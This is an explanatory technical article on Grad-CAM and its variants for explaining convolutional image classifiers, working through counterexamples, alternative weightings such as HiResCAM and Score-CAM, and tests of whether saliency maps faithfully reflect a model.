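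These negative names describe things that are absent from the photograph. A feature map that responds to sky can have a strongly negative weight and still add almost nothing to the Grad-CAM map, because its activations are close to zero. The list therefore includes evidence that would have counted against the class if it had been present, which neither the ordinary nor the negated Grad-CAM map can show. However, the list omits concepts whose feature maps have no name. For a photograph classified as "elevator door", the feature maps that responded to doors overlapped too little with labelled doors to be named, so "door" was missing from the list even though the Grad-CAM map marked the door.

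### The conference and journal versions

Some of the results above appear only in later versions of the paper. Selvaraju and colleagues presented the conference version in October 2017, and their journal article appeared online in October 2019.

The conference version reports localisation only for VGG-16 and refers readers to a longer preprint for the design tests. The journal version adds those tests and the results for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, as well as the pointing game, the segmentation results, the negated-gradient maps and the named feature maps.

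The two versions also state the relation to CAM differently. The conference paper equates $\alpha_k^c$ with $w_k^c$, although its formula for the score divides by $Z$. The journal version derives the relation step by step and includes the missing factor of $1/Z$. The heatmaps are identical after rescaling, but the factor matters when comparing unscaled values between layers of different sizes.

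## What averaging the gradients loses, and other weightings

Grad-CAM averages a feature map's gradients into a single weight, which loses nothing if global average pooling follows the map. But a fully connected layer can use the same feature differently in different places, which a single weight cannot represent.

### Two small counterexamples

Take a network with one feature map $A$ and one fully connected layer, which multiplies each cell by its own weight in $W$ and adds up the products:

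$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The score is 1 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 2. It depends only on the top left cell and would stay at 2 if the bottom right cell held 500. The gradient in each cell equals the cell's weight, so the average is 0.5 and Grad-CAM gives

$$0.5\,A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

The map is brightest in a cell that cannot affect the score. A different single weight would not help, because any positive weight leaves the bottom right cell five times as bright as the top left one.

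Averaging can also hide real evidence. With

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

the score is 3 + 1 = 4, and both active cells support the class. But the four gradients average to zero, so the map is blank.

The first example violates the dummy axiom, which requires a value of zero for any input that never affects the output. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) notes that Grad-CAM can violate this axiom whenever the gradient varies across a feature map.

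### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed multiplying the gradient and the activation cell by cell before adding up the feature maps:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

For the two examples this gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

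whose cells add up to the scores of 2 and 4. The same holds for any network in which a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps. The gradient is then the layer's weight for that cell, so each product is one of the terms that the network itself adds up. The total is the class score minus the bias. (A ReLU applied for display removes the negative terms, as in Grad-CAM.)

CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree up to a constant when a network ends in global average pooling followed by one linear layer. Ordinary ResNets, GoogLeNets and DenseNets end this way, so HiResCAM makes no difference at their last convolutional layer. To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin used versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling.

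The guarantee does not extend to networks like VGG-16, which have several fully connected layers. Suppose the score depends on one cell with activation $x$ through two hidden units:

$$S = \max(0,\, x-4) + \max(0,\, 4-x)$$

At $x = 5$ the score is 1 and the gradient is 1, so HiResCAM gives the cell a value of 5, five times the whole score. Setting the cell to zero would raise the score to 4. HiResCAM still gives zero to a cell that can never affect the score, but its other values no longer measure contributions.

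*Axiomatic Explanations* addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank feature map to the real one. As $x$ rises from 0 to 5, the gradient is −1 until $x$ reaches 4 and 1 after that, so it averages −0.6. Multiplying this average by 5 gives −3, which is exactly the change in the score as it goes from 4 to 1. This method requires many backward passes instead of one.

HiResCAM's maps can look worse even where they are exact. For the ResNet on Pascal VOC, their overlap with hand-drawn object outlines was 29.1%, compared with 31.8% for Grad-CAM. Online workers compared 250 pairs of maps, and for most classes they more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. HiResCAM's values are the actual terms of the score in this network, so Grad-CAM's better overlap came from areas it added. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with the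 object should never be used to test whether an explanation is correct. On chest scans, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

### Seeing through walls

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, reproduced the first counterexample in a full-sized classifier. They removed the final pooling step from a VGG-16, leaving feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. They then set the first fully connected layer's weights for the lowest nine rows of cells to zero, and kept them there while training the network on ImageNet.

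The top five rows of cells still draw on pixels further down the image, because each cell's receptive field is much larger than the cell itself. Only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, the "dead zone" that makes up 24% of the image, cannot influence the output. The network's top-5 accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 90.4% without the mask, so it was still a realistic classifier.

The researchers made 100 composite images, each with the upper part of one animal photograph above the bottom strip of another from the same class. They also generated 100 images of one animal on top of another of the same kind. For each map, they divided the size of the values in the dead zone by the size of the whole map:

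$$\mu = \frac{\|L_{\text{dead zone}}\|_2}{\|L\|_2}$$

A uniform map would score $\sqrt{0.24}$, or 49%, and a correct map would score 0%. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the composites and 21.6% on the generated images. Of the eight methods tested, only HiResCAM scored 0%.

HiResCAM, however, made the opposite error and left out areas that did have influence. Its gradients are zero in all nine masked rows, so its map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image had no influence. Pixels under a blank HiResCAM cell may therefore still have contributed through a neighbouring cell.

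Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a small network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and a single linear layer, whose weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are zero. All the other weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at every cell, hidden or not, satisfies

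$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\|m_{ij}\|_2$$

where the feature maps have $h \times w$ cells before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after it, and $m_{ij}$ is the image patch under the filter. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black.

This happens because Grad-CAM computes its weights from the visible half but applies them to the whole map, and the final ReLU keeps only positive sums. Before the ReLU, the sum at each cell of such a random network is as likely to be negative as positive. The theorem is therefore about an average over many networks and does not prove that a particular network will mark the hidden half. The trained VGG-16 is stronger evidence that Grad-CAM marks hidden regions in practice.

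### Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, objected that Grad-CAM often marked only one of several objects of the same class, or only part of an object. They imagined three feature maps of 80 cells each, with 15, 4 and 2 active cells. Every active cell has an activation and a gradient of 1, and all other values are 0. Averaging the gradients gives Grad-CAM weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the largest region appears 7.5 times as bright as the smallest.

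Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and gives each one its own coefficient. Writing $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient $\partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, the weight of a feature map is

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \gamma^k_{ij}\, \max\big(0,\, g^k_{ij}\big), \qquad \gamma^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g^k_{ij} \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

The coefficients come from the second and third derivatives of $\exp S_c$, which reduce to powers of $g$ when every later layer is linear or a ReLU. In the example, the weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, so the largest region is only 1.8 times as bright as the smallest.

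*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) found that real networks rarely show this effect. In VGG-16, the second term of the denominator is usually much smaller than 2, so nearly all the coefficients are close to ½. If the gradients in the example were 0.01 instead of 1, the three weights would be in the ratio 7.0 : 2.0 : 1, almost the same as Grad-CAM's 7.5 : 2 : 1.

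The remaining difference is that Grad-CAM++ removes negative gradients. In most cases, it did not do significantly better than Grad-CAM with only that change added. Lerma and Lucas also found that the derivation wrongly treats the coefficients as constants, even though they depend on the activations. The denominator in the coefficients can also get close to zero, which made a few of them enormous, including one below −1.3 million.

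Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied ImageNet photographs by each method's maps and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The average drop was 36.8% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% for Grad-CAM. This measure favours broad maps, which hide less of the photograph. Removing negative gradients tends to broaden a map, because cells that negative weights would have cancelled stay bright. In the dead-zone test, Grad-CAM++ scored 28.8% on the composites, which was worse than Grad-CAM.

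### XGrad-CAM

In 2020, Fu and colleagues derived weights from two axioms. Sensitivity requires that removing a feature map lower the score by the map's total contribution, and conservation requires that all the contributions add up to the score. Their method, XGrad-CAM, averages the gradients with more weight on the cells where the feature map is active:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}\; g^k_{ij}$$

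In the first counterexample, the weight is (1 × 2 + 5 × 0)/6 = 1/3, and the map is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.33 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.67 \end{bmatrix}$$

The cells add up to 2, as conservation requires, but most of the total is in the cell the network ignores. The axioms constrain how much a feature map contributes, but not where it contributes. XGrad-CAM accordingly scored 23.8% in the dead-zone test on the composites, about the same as Grad-CAM.

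### Score-CAM

Score-CAM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids gradients because of their noise and saturation. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph, rescales it to values between 0 and 1, and uses the result $H^k$ as a mask. The score of the masked photograph determines the feature map's weight:

$$\beta_k = S_c(x \odot H^k) - S_c(x_b), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{\exp \beta_k}{\sum_l \exp \beta_l}$$

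Here $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $x_b$ is a reference image. The choice of reference makes no difference in this case, because a constant subtracted from every $\beta_k$ cancels in the softmax.

The softmax also makes every weight positive, so no feature map can count against the class. The result also depends heavily on whether the software uses class scores or probabilities. If two masked photographs have class scores that differ by 5, one feature map gets 148 times the weight of the other. Probabilities differ by at most 1, so the ratio can't exceed about 2.7, and the final map is close to a plain sum of the feature maps for any class.

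Score-CAM needs a forward pass for every feature map, or 512 passes for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) found it roughly eight times slower than the gradient-based methods. Ablation-CAM needs a similar amount of computation, because it sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the relative fall in the score as the weight. On the composites, Score-CAM had the lowest dead-zone result (19.9%) after HiResCAM, but it still applies one weight to each whole feature map.

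### LayerCAM

Jiang and colleagues designed LayerCAM, published in 2021, to make use of earlier layers, whose feature maps have more cells. Grad-CAM's single weight per feature map works poorly there, so LayerCAM gives every cell its own weight, the positive part of its gradient:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \max\big(0,\, g^k_{ij}\big)\, A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

An edge outside the object then disappears if its gradient is zero or negative. Combining maps from several layers adds detail from the early layers to evidence about the class from the late ones. Eshghi and colleagues report that such combinations locate and segment objects better than single-layer maps. For aerial wildlife photographs, *On Thin Ice* (2025) chose LayerCAM and HiResCAM over Grad-CAM because the animals were often small or partly hidden.

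LayerCAM differs from HiResCAM only in discarding negative gradients, which has no effect in the two counterexamples. The table gives only the top left and bottom right cells because the other two are always zero.

| Method | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual contribution to the score | 2 and 0 | 3 and 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 and 2.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.14 and 0.71 | 1 and 0.33 |
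| XGrad-CAM | 0.33 and 1.67 | 3 and 1 |
| HiResCAM | 2 and 0 | 3 and 1 |
| LayerCAM | 2 and 0 | 3 and 1 |

### Between one weight and all of them

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues put Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at the two ends of a scale. They arrange the gradients in a matrix $G$ with a row for each cell and a column for each feature map. HiResCAM uses $G$ unchanged, while Grad-CAM replaces every column by its mean. Their own method, SVD-Fusion CAM, uses singular value decomposition to write $G$ as a sum of patterns and keeps only the strongest $k$:

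$$\hat G_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Here $u_i$ is a pattern over the cells, $v_i$ is a set of weights for the feature maps, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the pair. The method multiplies $\hat G_k$ by the activations cell by cell, sums the products over the feature maps, applies a ReLU, and combines the result with a map from a finer layer.

The tests used 1,401 Pascal VOC photographs and 859 brain scans with tumours. Lift is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the target, divided by the target's share of the image, so a uniform map scores 1. A map passes the pointing game if its brightest point lies on the target.

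| Method | Tumours: lift | Tumours: pointing game | VOC: lift | VOC: pointing game | VOC: overlap with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.9% | 1.53 | 89.0% | 37.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.76 | 23.6% | 1.40 | 88.2% | 42.8% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.65 | 7.2% | 1.14 | 61.3% | 15.0% |
| LayerCAM, last layer only | 1.67 | 30.7% | 1.37 | 84.8% | 39.8% |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.4% | 1.63 | 91.4% | 34.8% |
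| SVD-Fusion CAM | 2.31 | 43.3% | 1.71 | 94.7% | 26.1% |

The ranking of the methods depends on the measure. VOC objects fill 44% of the image on average, so broad maps overlap well with their boxes. This helps Grad-CAM++ come first in the last column, although it trails Grad-CAM in lift. XGrad-CAM's poor results are weak evidence of its usual performance, because the network's activation function allows negative values, which can bring the sum that XGrad-CAM divides by close to zero.

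SVD-Fusion CAM's advantage is in locating targets. Its truncated gradient matrix predicts the effect of small changes to the activations less accurately than HiResCAM's full gradient, because the strongest pattern contains only 30 to 35% of the gradient's squared size.

Much of the gain on tumours came from using a finer layer. Pituitary tumours cover 1.41% of the scan on average, which is less than one cell of the last layer's 8 by 8 grid. No choice of weights can show where in a cell a target lies. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside these tumours in 1.3% of scans, compared with 27.7% for SVD-Fusion CAM, which also uses a layer with 30 by 30 cells. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that a target should cover at least four cells.

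Adding a finer layer helped only when each cell had its own weight. Across all tumours, it raised SVD-Fusion CAM's pointing score from 25.8% to 43.3%. The score of a related method that gives each feature map one weight fell from 20.5% to 18.7%.

### Comparisons that should have been ties

Rankings also change with the network. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, tested several methods by restoring pixels in order of importance and tracking the predicted class's probability. Higher values are better:

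| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.517 | 0.508 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.578 | 0.506 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.444 | 0.498 |
| Score-CAM | 0.471 | 0.523 |
| ADAPT-CAM | 0.582 | 0.530 |

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' own method, ADAPT-CAM, reduces the weight of feature maps whose gradients change quickly and chooses its settings separately for each image. Its lead over the next best method is 0.004 on one network and 0.007 on the other, both smaller than the standard errors of about 0.012. It did much better on average drop, a measure the team left out because earlier researchers had found a flaw in it.

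Some of these differences should not exist, because ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling. This makes the gradient constant across each of its last feature maps, so Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM must give the same picture. Yet Sahar and colleagues report an average drop of 54.1% for Grad-CAM and 64.9% for XGrad-CAM. Their software probably took the activations from an earlier point in the last block, where the gradient still varies. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues deliberately took the feature maps just before the last activation function. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would have scored the same if they had taken them just after it.

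*Rethinking Gradient Weight's Influence over Saliency Map Estimation* (Fahim, Saqib and colleagues, 2022) multiplies every feature map by the HiResCAM map before applying Grad-CAM's weights. The formula rearranges to the HiResCAM map times the Grad-CAM map. On a standard ResNet-50 this is the square of the Grad-CAM map, so the brightest point is in the same place. The reported pointing score is nevertheless 59.5%, against 33.6% for Grad-CAM, so the gain presumably comes from the paper's smoothing and enlargement or from another difference in the software.

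### Why plain Grad-CAM remains common

In their review of 57 papers, Eshghi and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's wide use to its simplicity and to the range of networks it can explain. They found no weighting that is faithful, gives fine resolution, needs little computation and works on any network.

Many modern classifiers end in global average pooling and one linear layer, so HiResCAM would produce the same map as Grad-CAM. For a network with a single fully connected layer and no pooling, HiResCAM needs no more computation than Grad-CAM and avoids the averaging error. For VGG-16 and other networks with several fully connected layers, Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that gives class-specific maps and is guaranteed to mark only the regions the network used.

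## Testing whether the maps reflect the model

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) argues that comparing maps with human annotations can't establish whether the maps are correct. If a network recognises cows partly by the grass they stand on, a correct map for "cow" marks some of the grass and so poorly matches a box drawn by hand around the cow. The paper gives a similar example of a car and the road beneath it.

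Conversely, a method that merely traces outlines would mark the cow very well even for a network that used only the grass. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that people can annotate where a target is, but nobody has annotations of the evidence a network used. For a few simple networks, a proof can take the place of these annotations, as HiResCAM's does. For other networks, researchers have to test maps indirectly, by changing the photograph or the network and checking what happens.

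Many users don't test their maps. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from field photographs, and it reached 99.52% accuracy. They took its Grad-CAM maps as evidence that it relies on diseased parts of the leaf and not on the background. That may be true, but the maps are weak evidence for it, because a map cell over a leaf can also depend on the surrounding soil. Replacing the background and running the network again would test the claim directly.

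### Agreement with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as their reference because these measure how the class score changes when a patch of the image is covered. For 2,510 photographs from the Pascal VOC 2007 validation set, they computed the rank correlation between each method's map and the occlusion map. This correlation depends only on how each map ranks the locations. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

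| Method | Mean rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all earlier methods. The table supports a modest lead, but every value in it is low. Suppose occlusion ranks five regions of a dog photograph in the order head, body, legs, lawn, sky, and a saliency map ranks them body, lawn, head, sky, legs. With $d_i$ for the difference between a region's two ranks and $n$ for the number of regions, the usual formula gives

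$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 14}{5 \times 24} = 0.3$$

This map assigns more importance to the lawn than to the dog's head, and more to the sky than to its legs, yet it would still score better than every method in the table.

Some of the disagreement is probably harmless. Large parts of a photograph hardly affect the score, so both maps rank them almost arbitrarily, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The occlusion map is also an imperfect reference, because it depends on the size and colour of the mask and can miss evidence that is repeated elsewhere in the image. The correlation of 0.254 therefore doesn't measure how much of the disagreement comes from errors in Grad-CAM.

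On a network where both methods work, Grad-CAM and CAM differ only in Grad-CAM's final ReLU. CAM's lower value must therefore come from that ReLU or from the rebuilt network that CAM requires, not from worse weights.

### A cat, a dog and an airliner

In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered their photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat too slightly for a person to notice. VGG-16 then gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, and that of "tiger cat" fell to less than $10^{-16}$. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals, which the researchers took as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

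The map for "tiger cat" helps someone find the cat, but it can mislead someone who wants to know why the network answered "airliner". It explains the score of a class to which the network assigned almost no probability, but doesn't show how low that probability is. A reader who saw only this map would reasonably conclude that the network had recognised a cat.

The softmax makes such a result possible. A probability of $10^{-20}$ for "boxer" means that the airliner score was about 46 higher than the boxer score. An attack could produce that gap by raising the airliner score and leaving the boxer score almost unchanged. Grad-CAM computes the boxer map from the boxer score alone and usually rescales it for display, so the map can stay the same while the network's answer changes. Explaining that answer requires the map for "airliner".

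Nie and colleagues, by contrast, counted a similar result against guided backpropagation, whose map hardly changed in their experiment with the altered panda. Stability under attack is useful when a map is meant to locate objects, but a map meant to explain a label should change when the label does. People who control a network's training can also train it to produce misleading maps.

### Randomising the network

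A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test:

1. Compute a map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
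4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others trained. The main experiment randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. As a check, the paper tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | Effect of randomising the network | Verdict |
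|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost none | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost none | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change at once, but the object stays visible | Depends on the measure |

In one example, guided backpropagation produced practically indistinguishable maps for a trained network and a completely random one. The input was an X-ray from a contest in estimating children's ages from their bones. Nie and colleagues' image-recovery theorem suggests this would happen.

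Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the table suggests. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures of similarity, and on the structural similarity index (SSIM), Grad-CAM scored near the top, along with the two methods that failed. SSIM compares small patches, so two Grad-CAM maps may score as similar because both are smooth and coarse.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. Gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's broke up into disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit.

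### Why a random network can give a convincing map

Several of the saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any classifier. Adebayo and colleagues warn that people who see an object's outline in a map may read it as the reason for the network's answer.

They traced the resemblance to the convolution itself, using a network with a single 3 by 3 filter $w$, a ReLU and a sum over all cells. Away from the border, the gradient of the output $l$ at pixel $(i,j)$ is

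$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\; w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. In a patch of uniform sky, the nine nearby units are all on or all off, so every pixel there has the same gradient. Along the edge of a wing, some units are on and others off, and the gradient differs from its surroundings. The edge shows up even if the filter is random.

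Multiplying the gradient by the input creates a further problem, because the product is zero wherever the input is zero. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, every pixel outside the strokes is zero, so the map can only show the digit, whatever the gradient.

### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A correct map for a trained network marks the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same. The image then makes the two maps similar, even if the method depends on the network. ImageNet photographs could have the same effect, since they usually show one centred object.

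They therefore proposed comparing maps over several tasks. With $S(x;M)$ for the map of image $x$ on network $M$, $M_t$ for a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ for a random one, the effect of training on the map is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(T=t \mid X=x)\,\big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)$$

The earlier test considered only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones in which they knew what a correct map should show:

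- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. On whole digits, the guided backpropagation map now differed clearly from that of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy. On the same image, guided backpropagation marked the digit for one network and the shape for the other.
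- They placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one from a particular group of classes. It reached about 77%. The guided map marked only the espresso, whereas the maps from a random ResNet-18 and from one without this extra training marked both pictures.

Guided backpropagation thus depends on training more than the first test suggested. But the evidence consists of example maps that the researchers judged by eye, and each network had learned to ignore one of the two objects. A network trained to recognise both cats and dogs has filters for both, and its maps for "cat" and "dog" may still look the same. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomisation test, when done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

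### Does the test favour noise?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with two tests that gave conflicting results. For one, they blurred the 30 image regions with the highest values in each map, one after another, and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but much worse than all three on the randomisation test.

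One cause lies in SSIM. For each pair of patches $A$ and $B$, it multiplies a factor that compares their means by a factor that compares their patterns. The second factor is

$$\frac{\varepsilon + 2\operatorname{cov}(A,B)}{\varepsilon + \operatorname{var}(A) + \operatorname{var}(B)}$$

where var is a patch's variance, cov the covariance of the two patches, and $\varepsilon$ a small constant. With variances of 1, a covariance of 0.8 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this factor is 0.80. If both patches are independent noise, the covariance is 0 and the factor drops to 0.005. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that returned random dots would get an excellent score. Adebayo and colleagues had measured this themselves when they calibrated their measures: the average SSIM between a gradient map and pure noise was 0.00027. Gradient maps are noisy, so some of their success may come from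 the noise.

The other cause is that randomising the upper layers changes the model less than one might expect. If the trained lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a correct map leaves the lake dark before and after randomisation. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry activations past each block of layers unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

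Strong activations also tend to stay important under random weights. Suppose ten activations equal 10 and ten equal 1, and each is given its own weight drawn from the same normal distribution with mean zero. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's is larger only about 3% of the time. The brightest regions of the last trained feature maps will therefore usually dominate the map even after randomisation.

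Several members of this team had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, which also did badly on the randomisation test and well on the blurring test, so they had a stake in the outcome. The argument about noise still holds because it follows from the formula. The blurring result is harder to interpret because most ImageNet photographs contain one main object. Any map that traces that object will highlight regions whose blurring hurts the prediction, even if the map would be the same for another class.

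Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to changes in the network, but they recommend using the randomisation test only to pass or fail methods, not to rank those that pass. The test works well for this purpose. For example, Eigen-CAM builds its map from the strongest common pattern in the activations, without using the class. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that its maps barely changed when they randomised the classifier's final layer, which rules out Eigen-CAM as an explanation of a particular class.

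### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that do not alter the network. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the brightest in the map, and tracks the probability of the class. If the map is right, the probability should fall quickly. Insertion starts from a degraded image and restores the pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly. The area under each probability curve summarises the result, and a better map gives a lower area for deletion and a higher one for insertion.

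Suppose two maps of the same photograph give these probabilities:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The area equals the step of 0.25 times the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring values. For map A this gives 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.31. Map B gives 0.54, so map A is better at finding the pixels that this prediction depends on.

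The result depends on what replaces the pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a classifier can mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon, so for insertion they began with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, which has no sharp borders. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

The two curves also favour different kinds of map. In *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a finer grid made the maps sharper, and the deletion area improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion area worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. Deletion guided by a sharp map removes the decisive spot at once, whereas insertion guided by a spread-out map restores more of the supporting context early on. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real photograph, while insertion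 starts far from it.

These curves remain a standard test in 2026. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a plausible heatmap is not enough and that one has to alter the image. Their method is one of several that search directly for high-scoring regions. They divide a photograph into 64 regions and look for a small set that keeps the class probability high when everything else is hidden. A simple greedy search, which adds the best remaining region at each step, takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the network. They shorten the search by first finding a good set of starting regions.

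Such methods lead the rankings, as expected, because they optimise almost exactly what the test measures. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that the test is sound. A search over thousands of masked images may also find a combination that happens to get a high class score from the network for reasons unrelated to the original photograph.

### Retraining after removal

A photograph with half its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training set. When the probability falls, the network may have lost its evidence, or it may simply be reacting to the holes, as in the experiments where blacked-out tiles turned a flatworm into a crossword puzzle. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two with a procedure they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

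1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the most important 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A large fall means that the map found pixels with information that the rest of the image lacks.

They first removed pixels at random. With 90% of the pixels gone, a ResNet-50 trained on intact images classified 0.5% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 76.68% when the test images were intact. After retraining on images with pixels removed in the same way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, not from missing information.

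Testing a ranking by removing inputs without retraining the model can mislead. Hooker and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset in which each example had 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the class. They ranked the numbers in the worst possible way, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless numbers, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

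They then tested 18 versions of the saliency methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, training five networks for every setting. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, did worse than a single map. Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

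Grad-CAM was not in that comparison, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) included it in a smaller one on CIFAR-10. When pixels were removed according to guided backpropagation or integrated gradients, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The researchers suspected that its smooth maps helped it, so they smoothed the maps of their own method, which then did about as well as Grad-CAM.

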